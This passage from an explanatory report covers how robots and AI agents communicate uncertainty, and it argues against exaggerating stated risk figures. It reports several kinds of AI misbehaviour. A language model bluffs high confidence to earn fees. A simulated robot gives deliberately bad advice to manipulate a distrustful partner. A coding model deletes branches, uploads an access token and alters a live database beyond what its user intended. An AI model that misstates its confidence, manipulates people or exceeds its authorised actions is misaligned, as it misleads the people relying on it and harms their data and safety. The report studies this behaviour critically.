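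The researchers showed these recordings to 210 people in the United Kingdom, who took the Helper's side. After each of the Worker's replies, they judged whether it had placed the right piece and chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Each person saw one of five versions:

- **Original:** the Worker's own message, which often just repeated the Helper's words.
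- **Described:** the same message plus a precise description of the piece the Worker had placed.
- **Well-aimed hedge:** the description plus an expression of doubt. The researchers used the correct answers to add this to about half of the wrong moves and to none of the right ones.
- **Model's own hedge:** the description plus the same expression of doubt, added whenever the model's stated beliefs were spread widely over the pieces.
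- **Visible board:** the original message, with a view of the Worker's board.

Only 36% of the moves were right. The last column below is a calculation from that figure and the acceptance rates.

| Version | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Accepted moves that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% | 37% |
| Described | 79% | 57% | 44% |
| Well-aimed hedge | 74% | 36% | 54% |
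| Model's own hedge | 60% | 50% | 41% |
| Visible board | 65% | 30% | 55% |

With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The Worker's description of the piece cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, even though the Worker sounded as confident as before. It worked because people knew which piece they wanted and could see that the Worker had described a different one. Well-aimed hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves by a further 21 points, to about the level among people who could see the board.

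The model's own hedges brought no significant improvement over the description alone. The model hedged on 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. That is only slightly higher than the 64% error rate across all moves, so the hedges were almost no help in deciding which moves to doubt. They still influenced people, who accepted correct moves only 49% of the time when they saw a hedge, compared with 87% for people who saw the same moves without one.

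Another result suggests why a description of what a machine detected may be more dependable than the machine's stated confidence. Poelitz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on boards with more pieces that looked like the right one. The models made many more mistakes, but their stated uncertainty hardly rose. They often moved their confidence to a single lookalike instead of spreading it over several. A robot could similarly mistake cleaning fluid for a nerve agent and state a misleadingly high probability. If it also said "I detected a solvent near the sink", a partner who knows the building might still recognise the error.

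These people were judging recordings, and their choices had no consequences. They also knew exactly which piece was right, and a scouting partner often lacks that kind of knowledge. A description of the robot's readings can reveal a mistake only if the partner knows something to compare it with.

### When a person and a machine do better together

A team can be more accurate than either member only if they make different mistakes and have some way to tell whose answer to follow. Suppose the robot and its partner each judge 80% of buildings correctly and their errors are independent. Both are right 64% of the time, both are wrong 4%, and they disagree in the remaining 32%.

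| How they settle disagreements | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin, or always follow the same member | 80% |
| Follow the right member 75% of the time | 88% |
| Always follow the right member | 96% |

Two good judges gain nothing from each other until they have a way to decide whom to believe when they disagree. If they rely on the same evidence, such as the same overheard conversation, they will also tend to be wrong in the same cases and disagree less often.

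The falling-dots experiment by Li and Steyvers met both conditions when the AI's confidence was informative, and people and the AI together then did better than either alone. In the 2018 scouting experiment, the students had no sensors of their own, but they were still more accurate than their robot because its confidence figures helped them decide which of its verdicts to doubt.

More often, extra information makes people accept more of a machine's answers without making them better at rejecting the wrong ones. Poelitz and colleagues summarise several such results. Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations helped people accept correct advice but not reject incorrect advice. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations could make people more willing to accept an AI's recommendations without improving performance more than confidence figures alone did. Kim and colleagues found that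 hedges such as "I'm not sure" instead made people accept fewer answers overall, without making them more accurate.

The description in the puzzle study worked where many explanations don't, probably because people could compare it directly with something they knew. An explanation that only makes the machine's reasoning sound sensible gives them nothing to test. A robot should likewise report what its partner can check against their own knowledge, which is easier with "I heard two people arguing about a delivery" than with "My analysis indicates hostile intent."

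### A firm 30% and a shaky 30%

To add what they know, a partner also needs to be told how much evidence is behind the robot's number. Suppose one robot reports 30% because 300 of the 1,000 buildings where it had such readings were dangerous, and another reports 30% because 3 of 10 were. The partner has searched 40 other buildings with the same readings and found 4 of them dangerous.

| | Robot's record | With the partner's 40 buildings added |
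|---|---|---|
| Firm estimate | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 304 of 1,040 (29%) |
| Shaky estimate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |

The partner should wear gear in the first case and not in the second. The partner can't tell the two cases apart if the robot says only "30%", but can if it says "3 of the 10 buildings where I had readings like these". Adding the two records together is fair only if the partner's buildings are similar to the robot's and no building appears in both.

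If the partner has nothing to add, wearing gear is the right choice at this door under either estimate, because 30% is above the threshold. But the shaky estimate should change faster afterwards. If the next three such buildings are dangerous, it rises to 6 of 13, or 46%, while the firm one stays at 30%.

A range is another way to show how firm an estimate is. Designers sometimes worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). The 1,122 participants read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, while others also saw a range or read that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower."

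Average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence (higher ratings mean more trust). Only the drop for the sentence was significant. The sentence also slightly lowered trust in the report's writers, but not in a second experiment.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with a figure much closer to a hazard warning. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but did not affect trust in its source. In their studies, saying that the figure was uncertain, without giving numbers, could lower trust in both the figure and its source. Readers given only that statement can't tell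 how much to doubt the figure, so the two caveats also differ in how useful they are.

People also differ in how they react to a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research in which 25–49% of people saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw it as the opposite.

People may not notice how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people found the number about equally uncertain. Readers had no context for judging whether the range was large. An agent can provide that context by saying how high the probability must be for a precaution to be worth taking. If it says "Between 25% and 40%, so gear is worth wearing even at the low end," its partner knows that the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If it says "Between 10% and 50%, and gear is worth wearing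 above 22%," the partner can see that a better estimate could change whether to wear gear.

When uncertainty is too vague to express as a range, for example because nobody has tested the sensor in dusty buildings, the agent can rate the quality of its evidence. Early in the pandemic, researchers in Britain gave 6,489 people an estimate of the share of COVID-19 patients who would die, and most participants also got a note on the quality of the evidence. A note that the evidence was poor generally lowered people's trust in the estimate and their willingness to use it, although some of the differences in the last of three experiments were not statistically significant. A note that the quality could be high or low had much the same effect. Calling the evidence good made little difference compared with saying nothing about its quality.

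So people seem to assume that an unlabelled figure has reasonable evidence behind it. A robot whose sensor is poorly tested therefore has to say so, and preferably say why, as in "Nobody has tested my chemical sensor in dust like this." Given the reason, a partner who sees no dust can ignore the caveat.

### Chance, ignorance and two bounds

In a brief about catastrophes caused by AI, Lohn argues that a single probability is the wrong tool when uncertainty comes more from ignorance than from chance. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but depending on the unseen sides, it could be anywhere from one in six to four in six.

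Lohn calls the one in six Belief, meaning the strength of the evidence in favour, and the four in six Plausibility, meaning whatever the evidence against has not ruled out. The gap between the two measures ignorance. With no ignorance, both equal the probability. Belief here differs from an agent's belief in a POMDP, which is an ordinary probability.

Two robots can therefore report the same 33% and mean different things:

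| | Evidence for danger | Evidence against | Unknown | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that has scanned everything | 33% | 67% | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Robot that has scanned little | 10% | 20% | 70% | 10% | 80% | 33% |

The probability in the last column follows Lohn's formula, which divides the evidence for danger by the total evidence and so ignores the unknown part. A partner who hears "33%, but most of the building is unscanned" has good reason to give their own knowledge more weight.

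The distinction matters even more when two reports have to be combined. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% sure of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, a standard method called Dempster's rule gives 4%. If two robots at a door gave these reports, 32% would be above the threshold for wearing gear and 4% would be below it.

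But the 4% assumes that danger and safety were equally likely to begin with. If both robots started from the 20% base rate, Bayes' rule combines their estimates of 15% and 20% into 15%, because the second robot's readings left its estimate at the base rate. A robot can avoid much of this confusion, without any new mathematics, by reporting its starting point and its readings.

The main objection to giving only the two bounds is that a partner at a door has to decide whether to wear gear. Belief of 10% suggests going in without it, and Plausibility of 80% suggests wearing it. Anyone who tries to keep average losses low and puts on the gear is acting as if the probability were above 22%, even if they don't name a figure. The bounds can also be turned into one number in several ways. Dropping the unknown 70% gives 33%, splitting it equally between danger and safety gives 45%, and applying the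 20% base rate to it gives 24%.

A partner could instead take the cautious approach of always acting on the Plausibility. They would then wear gear wherever the robot knew little, even in the safest towns. That may be acceptable to someone who dreads injury, but it means taking the same precautions when the robot is ignorant as when it has real evidence of danger.

Lohn accepts some of these difficulties: different methods of combining evidence can give different and sometimes paradoxical answers, and experts have had more practice estimating probabilities than Belief. The proposal is more modest than the brief's title suggests. Policymakers would still request a probability, but would also ask what evidence there is for the risk and what evidence there is against it. A robot can do the same by giving its best single estimate for the decision, then saying what it has not been able to examine.

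### When to look before deciding

Ignorance is most useful to report when somebody can do something about it. Suppose the partner can look through a back window, that this takes 15 seconds, and that it always reveals whether the building is dangerous. They then put on gear only if it is. With a probability of danger *p*, Wang and colleagues' 2018 costs give three average losses:

- going in without gear: 180*p* seconds
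- wearing gear: 40 seconds
- checking first: 15 + 40*p* seconds

Checking first is better than going straight in without gear when 15 + 40*p* < 180*p*, which means *p* is above 15/140, or about 11%. It is better than putting the gear on at once when 15 + 40*p* < 40, which means *p* is below 25/40, or 62.5%. So the partner should check first when *p* is between about 11% and 62.5%.

| Probability of danger | No gear | Gear | Check first | Best choice |
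|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 s | 40 s | 17 s | No gear |
| 20% | 36 s | 40 s | 23 s | Check |
| 33% | 59 s | 40 s | 28 s | Check |
| 69% | 124 s | 40 s | 43 s | Gear |

A check saves the most time at the 22% threshold, where gear and no gear are equally good. Even there, a perfect check saves only 31 seconds before subtracting the time the check takes, so one that takes longer than that is never worthwhile in this game.

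A more serious injury changes only the lower bound. Somebody who would accept an hour's delay to avoid being hurt should check when the probability is between 15/3,560, or about 0.4%, and 62.5%. The upper bound stays the same because wearing gear and a perfect check both remove the risk of injury. This partner would otherwise wear gear at every door, but can now check after an all-clear and lose about 16 seconds on average instead of 40.

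An imperfect check is worth making over a narrower range of probabilities. If it catches 90% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe buildings, a partner who follows its result loses 19 + 50*p* seconds on average. Checking is then the best choice only when *p* is between about 15% and 42%.

These calculations assume that the check brings new evidence. A second look at the same camera image would mostly repeat what the robot has already counted, even if it made the partner feel surer. A robot should therefore suggest a check only when it would fill a gap in the robot's own observations and the answer could change what the partner does. Even if the robot has scanned only one room in ten, the partner should go in without another check when the remaining risk is clearly below 11%.

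In the doctor's office example, the robot could report: "I estimate a 33% chance that you will be injured if you go in without gear. I saw no gunmen, but I heard a suspicious conversation. If I hadn't heard it, my estimate would be 11%. I can't see the back room, so I suggest looking through its window before you decide."

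## How trust responds to errors, and whether to adjust the stated number

If a robot accurately estimates a 33% chance of danger in the doctor's office, a partner who puts on gear because of that estimate will find no danger two times in three. They may trust the robot less at the next door, even though its estimate was sound. Designers can have the robot explain itself afterwards, or change the number it states beforehand so that people react to it as they should.

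### Trust follows the partner's own results

In 2017, Wang and colleagues studied 105 people over three missions with a robot whose camera could not detect gunmen. People rated their trust in the robot's ability after each mission. Those who followed its first recommendation in the next mission had given significantly higher ratings after the previous one than those who ignored it, so the ratings were somewhat related to behaviour.

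The researchers then compared people's trust in the robot by whether they had followed its wrong verdict and the correct one that came next. People who ignored the wrong verdict and followed the correct one trusted the robot significantly more than everyone else. The other groups did not differ significantly from one another. People who followed the robot both times, which looks like the most trusting behaviour, ended up with about as little trust as people who ignored it both times.

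Over a whole mission, trust also tracked people's own correct decisions more closely than it tracked their obedience. The table shows correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Correlation with trust after the mission | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the person followed the robot | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| How often the person decided correctly | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

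By the third mission, differences in correct decisions accounted for about 29% of the variation in trust, and differences in obedience for about 8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that trust may depend more on understanding when the robot is right than on believing that it is right.

The correlations cannot show that good decisions cause trust, because the analysis pooled people who had received four different kinds of message. A person who heard "I am 55% confident" had reason to ignore the robot's verdict and perhaps also to think well of the robot, so the message could have produced both the good decision and the trust. Some of the low trust ratings may also reflect the fatal injuries in this version of the task, which sent people back to the start.

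### Admitting a mistake

In the 2018 experiment, admitting each mistake and promising to learn from it had no significant overall effect on anything that Wang and colleagues measured. A sentence such as "It seems that my assessment of the informant's house was incorrect" may have helped slightly when the robot had given no confidence figure:

| Trust (1–7) | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence |
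|---|---|---|
| No admission | 2.86 | 5.09 |
| Admission and promise | 3.13 | 5.05 |

The promise helped more in one column than in the other, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Even if the difference is real, the promise raised trust by about a quarter of a point, compared with about two points for the confidence figure.

The robot in that experiment also went on making the same kind of mistake until the mission ended. Wang and colleagues proposed a robot that would lower its confidence in its camera each time it missed a hazard. Suppose such a robot starts out 95% sure that its camera catches 90% of hazards, and allows a 5% chance that the camera has degraded and catches only half. With the base rate of 20% and the false-alarm rate of 10% from the earlier example, its estimates would change like this:

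| Hazards missed so far | Probability that the camera has degraded | Probability of danger after a silent scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% |
| 1 | 21% | 5% |
| 2 | 57% | 8% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% |

Each hazard the camera caught in the meantime would be evidence that it works, and would slow the rise in the stated chance of danger. After the first miss, the robot could say, "I missed a gunman. My camera may be failing, so a silent scan now means about a 5% chance of danger, not 3%." Unlike a promise to learn, this tells the partner, before the next door, what has changed.

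A robot may also be able to protect trust before it makes a mistake. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot could try to collect an object on its own or ask its supervisor to steer the arm. A model fitted to when supervisors stepped in suggests that asking for help with difficult objects could raise trust. A robot that took trust into account when deciding whether to ask also performed better than one that didn't. The scouting robot similarly asks its partner to look through a window into a room that the robot cannot see.

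### When a warning comes to nothing

A camera that misses a gunman may be faulty, but a 20% warning isn't wrong just because no hazard follows. In LeClerc's first road-salting game, a player who salts on five nights with a 20% chance of frost spends $5,000 to avoid an average loss of $6,000, and there will be no frost on about four of those nights. If frost came on all five, the 20% forecast would be badly wrong.

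People still tend to judge a warning by what happened next, as they did with the financial adviser in Collins and Mandel's studies. They see the outcome but not the probability, and they notice the money spent on salt more easily than the accident it might have prevented.

Some models of trust use the same scoring. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a scouting robot that gains trust when its recommendation matches what is in the building and loses trust when it doesn't. A failure counts twice as much as a success, to reflect evidence that failures affect people more. Suppose this robot recommends gear only at doors with a 33% chance of danger. That advice is right because 33% is above the 22% threshold, but it would match the outcome at only one door in three. Trust would settle at 1/(1 + 2 × 2), or 20% of its maximum. If the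 robot's advice matched the outcome nine times in ten, trust would settle at about 82%.

One outcome says little about whether a 20% estimate was sound. A night without frost is only 1.2 times as likely if the true chance was 5% as it is if the true chance was 20%. But after 20 such warnings in a row with no frost, and with independent outcomes, the lower figure fits the record about 31 times better. The agent's follow-up should therefore depend on its record:

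| What happened | What it suggests | What the agent can say |
|---|---|---|
| One 20% warning, no hazard | Almost nothing | "I expected this four times in five. Of my last 50 warnings at 20%, 11 were followed by frost." |
| Twenty 20% warnings, no hazard | The estimates are probably too high | "None of my last 20 warnings was followed by frost. I am lowering my estimates." |
| A hazard after a 3% estimate | Perhaps bad luck, perhaps a fault | "I gave this a 3% chance. I am checking whether a sensor missed something." |
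| A hazard that a working sensor should have caught | A fault is more likely | "My camera missed this. I now trust its all-clears less." |

Nobody in the scouting or salting experiments received such follow-ups, so we can only guess at their effect. But an apology after the first case would mislead people, because it would imply that the agent should have given a different number.

### The case for overstating

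If people respond too weakly to small probabilities, a designer could compensate by stating higher ones. For example, a salting player with the average reported cutoff of 31% would have salted on a night with a 20% chance of frost if the forecast had said "35%".

A designer might also have the robot exaggerate the risk because people often give a machine's advice too little weight. Suppose the partner thinks there is a 10% chance of danger, the robot correctly says 33%, and the partner settles halfway between the two, at 21.5%. That is just under the threshold for wearing gear, so they go in without it. If the robot said 45%, the halfway point would be 27.5%, and they would put the gear on.

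In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) trained a model on thousands of interactions to predict how people use an AI's advice. They then used that model to work out how the AI should misstate its confidence. They tested hundreds of participants on four tasks with images, text or tables of data, and found that showing the AI as more confident than it was could improve people's final predictions.

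The measure of improvement combined people's accuracy with their confidence, and greater confidence is not always a benefit. Someone deciding whether to wear gear also has to weigh the delay against the risk of injury, which a score for correct predictions leaves out.

Later experiments weaken the case for exaggerating the stated number. Li and Steyvers's large gains came from confidence that separated an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and when Nizri and colleagues corrected an AI's probabilities, people's actions changed little. In *As Confidence Aligns*, people's own confidence moved towards the AI's, so an exaggerated number may also distort how sure people are of their own judgment. None of these studies repeated Vodrahalli and colleagues' test, so they don't refute its result.

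Exaggeration also has a precedent in weather forecasting. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) found that when the American broadcaster gave a low probability of rain, it rained less often than forecast. This makes sense if viewers mind an unexpected soaking more than an unexpectedly dry day. But suppose it rains on only 5% of the days with a "20%" forecast. If covering a building is worthwhile only when the chance of rain is above 10%, a roofer who relies on the forecast will cover it on all those days, even though the actual chance is too low to justify it.

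### Why one distortion cannot suit everyone

Under the scouting costs, the same exaggeration can help one partner and harm another. Suppose the robot doubles its figures and visits one building with a 15% chance of danger and another with a 30% chance. One partner correctly wears gear when the stated figure is above 22%, while another waits until it passes 44%.

| Average loss over the two buildings | Honest figures | Doubled figures |
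|---|---|---|
| Partner who wears gear above 22% | 67 s | 80 s |
| Partner who wears gear above 44% | 81 s | 67 s |
| Partner who wears gear above 44% and knows about the doubling | 81 s | 81 s |

Doubling the stated number saves the overconfident partner 14 seconds but makes the careful one lose 13. A designer who knew that most partners were overconfident could still lower the average loss this way, but would be giving bad advice to the partners who had understood the task.

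The last row shows what happens when a partner finds out about the exaggeration. A partner who knows the figures are doubled can halve them and will act as if the robot had been honest. One who only suspects exaggeration doesn't know how much to subtract and may discount too much. Partners can also discover the exaggeration from the robot's record, since only 15 of every 100 buildings it puts at 30% will turn out to be dangerous. The robot therefore can't defend its warnings by citing how often they come true.

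An error in the stated number also carries over when people combine it with other evidence. If a partner hears voices that the robot missed, and voices are four times as likely in a dangerous building as in a safe one, an honest estimate of 15% becomes 41%. If the robot had doubled its estimate to 30%, the result would be 63%, high enough for the partner to skip a 15-second look through the window when looking would have been the best choice. A coding assistant that reports a risk of 1% instead of 0.5% for each command raises the apparent risk over 100 independent commands from 39% to 63%.

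Exaggeration is also deceptive, even when the motive is kind, because it works only while the partner believes the figure is the robot's real estimate. The partner then makes a choice about their own safety based on an inflated figure, and has no chance to object to the designer's view of which risks are worth taking.

### Agents that gain from being believed

So far the designer has wanted the partner to choose well. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines an agent with a different aim, because it earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The user can do the task herself, which always works but takes more effort, or pay the agent, which may fail. Suppose success is worth 10, the effort of doing the task herself counts as a loss of 6, and the fee is 2. Doing it herself leaves her with 4. Delegating leaves her with 10*p* − 2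 on average, where *p* is the agent's chance of success, so delegating is better only if *p* is above 60%.

The agent knows whether its chance of success on the task is high or low, and reports one or the other. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how capable it is. She sees the outcome only if she delegates the task, and then updates her opinion of the agent before the next one.

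The main result is that strategic agents will not report honestly in any equilibrium of the two-round game. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Suppose the user believed that every high report was honest. She would blame bad luck for a failure after a high report, so an agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation for honesty. A strategic agent would start to exaggerate, and her belief would no longer be justified.

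How much the agent exaggerates in the first round depends on its reputation and its patience. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it always reports a high chance of success. If it could lose the user's trust after one failure, it always reports a high chance only when it cares enough about the immediate fee. Otherwise, it exaggerates on only some of the hard tasks. It may sometimes hide a high chance of success, but only if the user thinks honest agents are in the minority.

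Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told the model its true chance of success. Across 100 combinations of reputation and patience, it reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and 56% of those it would probably fail. If the two kinds of task are equally common, only about 64% of its high-confidence reports are for tasks it would probably complete. The model bluffed less than the theory predicts, partly because it estimated a 68% chance that the user would accept a high-confidence report, when she was certain to accept it.

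In a second test, the model had to judge its own chance of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly:

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Confidence in right answers minus confidence in wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when it reported at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The second row matters most to a user, because exaggeration made it harder to tell good answers from bad. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the behaviour measured in the first test eliminates 68% of what users would gain from an honest agent. Even a user who knows exactly how the model reports can recover less than a third of that loss, because the model gives the same high report for many easy and hard tasks, and the user can't tell them apart from the report. A robot that doubled every figure would not cause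 this particular loss, since its partner could halve them.

These calculations used formulas in place of human users, and the game lasted two rounds. A scouting robot has less reason to bluff if its own reward also falls when a person is injured. But the result shows that even a well-calibrated agent can have reason to bluff if its rewards depend on people accepting its reports.

Rewarding a robot for the team's success doesn't rule out manipulation either. In Guo and colleagues' simulation of 15 buildings, the robot was rewarded for finishing quickly and keeping its partner healthy. In one version, it assumed that a distrustful partner would do the opposite of what it recommended. It then learned to recommend going in without gear to get such a partner to wear it. When trust was near the middle and the partner was hard to predict, it sometimes gave bad advice to make the partner reliably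 distrustful.

The manipulation stopped when the robot assumed that a distrustful partner would ignore it and use their own judgment. When the robot was accurate, initial trust was low, and the partner did ignore the robot, the team scored −711 on average if the robot made this assumption and −809 if it expected opposition.

Guo and colleagues corrected most of the manipulation by adding a reward for gaining trust, which was largest at the start of the mission. With that reward, the robot that wrongly expected opposition scored −763. The simulation had no human participants, and the added reward can favor the wrong recommendation. The robot earns it when its recommendation matches what is in the building. In the simulation, gear was worth wearing when the probability of a hazard was above about 47%, so the recommendation most likely to earn the reward was nearly always the better one. If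 gear were worth wearing above 22%, the same reward would encourage the robot to say "no gear" at 33%, even though wearing it would be better.

### What developers ask of their models

Two leading AI developers have published rules that bear on deliberate exaggeration. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the spec's five values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Another is strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

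The new text also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, because this undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out consequences that a person has overlooked, but should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their decision. The passage is about instructions, but it also applies well to exaggerated probabilities. A robot that says 40% because it thinks its partner's threshold is too high has made the partner's decision for them, when it could have explained the threshold.

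*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, says that Claude should be calibrated and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. It also says that Claude should not create false impressions, whether through false statements or through true ones with misleading emphasis. A robot that followed these rules could not say 40% when it believed 20%, and it could not show the 20% under a flashing red light that made danger seem almost certain.

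These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, but models don't always comply. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Keeping the number and changing the rest

A designer who worries that people will ignore a small risk can leave the estimate alone and change the recommendation, the prominence of the warning or what happens if the person does nothing.

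If people compare a correct probability with the wrong threshold, a recommendation that states the right threshold addresses that mistake. It also lets a partner with different costs see where they disagree. But people may ignore it, as LeClerc's players often ignored advice given without a probability. Secretly doubling the probability might work better for someone who acts only when it reaches 44%, at least until they found out. The salting experiments never included a deliberately altered probability, so they can't show which approach would have prevented more losses.

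An agent can make a warning more prominent when more is at stake, without making the hazard seem more likely. A 1% chance of losing a year's work may deserve a message in the middle of the screen, while a 30% chance of losing a temporary file does not. The message should explain why it is so prominent, as in "Unlikely, but you could not undo it," so that people don't assume the hazard is likely.

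Changing the default can do more, because it protects people who never read the message. Suppose a command has a 0.5% chance of erasing files that would take two hours to replace. The average loss is 36 seconds, so a coding assistant should make a ten-second backup unless the user declines. A user who already has a copy can decline, and the unadjusted 0.5% helps them decide. The method suits precautions that take little effort and are easy to refuse, so it doesn't suit wearing gear at every door.

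## Language-model agents that ask people to approve risky actions

Agents built on language models ask their users for permission before many risky actions. A coding assistant can back up a file before deleting it, but it can't take back a password it has sent to the wrong place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples of mistakes from the company's own log. Its model misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work in a shared code base. It uploaded an engineer's access token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. It also tried to alter a database that a live service was using. Each time, the model was trying to help and did more than its user intended.

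A user asked to approve a command such as "delete backup_old" can't tell from the command whether the folder holds the only copy of something, and the request often gives no probability for this hidden hazard. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

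### Where a language model's probability comes from

The scouting robot calculates its probability from the error rates of its sensors. A language model has no such error rates for judging a folder by its name and contents, so developers have to get a probability another way. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts the usual methods into three groups, shown in the first three rows below. Developers can also train a model to express its confidence.

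| Method | What happens when the question is "Does anyone still need this folder?" | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stated figure | The model writes "4%" in its answer | What the model has learned to write in such cases |
| Word probabilities | A program reads the probability the model gave to each word as it wrote | How sure the model was of its next word |
| Repeated samples | A program asks the question many times and compares the answers | How consistent the model is |
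| Trained confidence | The model answers after training on examples that pair answers with suitable confidence | Whatever the training examples used as their standard |

None of these is necessarily the probability that the user will lose something. The word "folder" can have a low probability just because "directory" would have done as well. Sampling several answers comes closer, because the answers can be compared by meaning. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's confidence in a statement as the share of its sampled answers that do not contradict it. If nine answers in ten agree that the folder is unused and one mentions a program that needs it, the model's confidence that the folder is unused is about 90%.

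Sampling has two weaknesses for rare hazards. If the model would mention a danger in 4% of its answers, ten answers would all omit it 66% of the time. And if the folder has a misleading name, every answer may repeat the same mistake.

### Confidence in words, inside the model and in fact

A model's wording can fail to match its internal confidence, and its internal confidence can fail to match the facts. Researchers call the first match faithfulness. The second is calibration. Eikema and colleagues score a statement's faithfulness as

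1 − |how certain it sounds − how confident the model is|

with both quantities between 0 and 1. A statement that sounds 95% certain but agrees with only half of the model's other answers scores 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Over a whole test, a score of 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the confidence.

Eikema and colleagues tested three small open models on trivia questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53, so a reader could learn almost nothing about their confidence from their wording. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores only to 0.55 to 0.59. The researchers then sampled ten answers to each training question, added a phrase such as "likely" to match how much the answers agreed, and trained the models on the results. The best version of this training raised the scores to 0.71 to 0.79, but it lowered the largest model's accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage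 points.

The method would need different phrases for risky commands. Its scale uses "certain" for any confidence above 90% and "impossible" for anything up to 10%. An assistant trained on it could estimate a 4% chance that a folder is in use and still tell the user that the folder is certainly unused.

Models that reason at length before answering are harder to assess, because their confidence can change along the way. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, estimated internal confidence at each step in three ways: from word probabilities, from those probabilities combined with the model's hidden states (its internal activity), and from repeated samples. Another model scored how certain each step sounded. The table gives results for two open-weight models on olympiad mathematics and on a set of very hard expert questions:

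| | 8B model, mathematics | 8B model, expert questions | 32B model, mathematics | 32B model, expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 63% | 6% | 87% | 11% |
| How certain the wording sounded (0–1) | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Internal confidence, lowest and highest estimate (0–1) | 0.73–0.91 | 0.65–0.73 | 0.79–0.89 | 0.61–0.82 |

Both models became far less accurate on the expert questions but sounded only somewhat less certain. Their internal confidence also stayed high, so wording that reflected it more faithfully would not have warned the reader. This comparison between confidence and accuracy is loose because the confidence figures are averages over reasoning steps, and mostly sound steps can still lead to a wrong answer.

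Hesitant language is not a reliable warning either. After one model was trained on long examples of reasoning, the apparent certainty of its wording on graduate-level science questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence rose slightly on both measures that Gani and colleagues used. The model had learned to question and correct itself in writing without becoming less sure. Prompts that ask models to match their wording to their confidence had helped other models but made almost no difference to reasoning models. The three measures of internal confidence also disagreed about the same text, so a designer who wants wording to match it first has to choose a measure.

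These were open-weight models, and the strongest current models may do better. But Poelitz and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-5.5, whose stated uncertainty hardly rose when more lookalike pieces made its task harder. Developers should therefore treat a model's "4%" as uncalibrated and check it against records of what happened after earlier requests.

### How people read a model's doubts

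People can misunderstand even a sound figure. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels. Some took a percentage to mean the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

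"85% confident" would be at least as ambiguous on a permission request. It could mean that the command will run, that it matches what the user asked for, or that it will do no damage.

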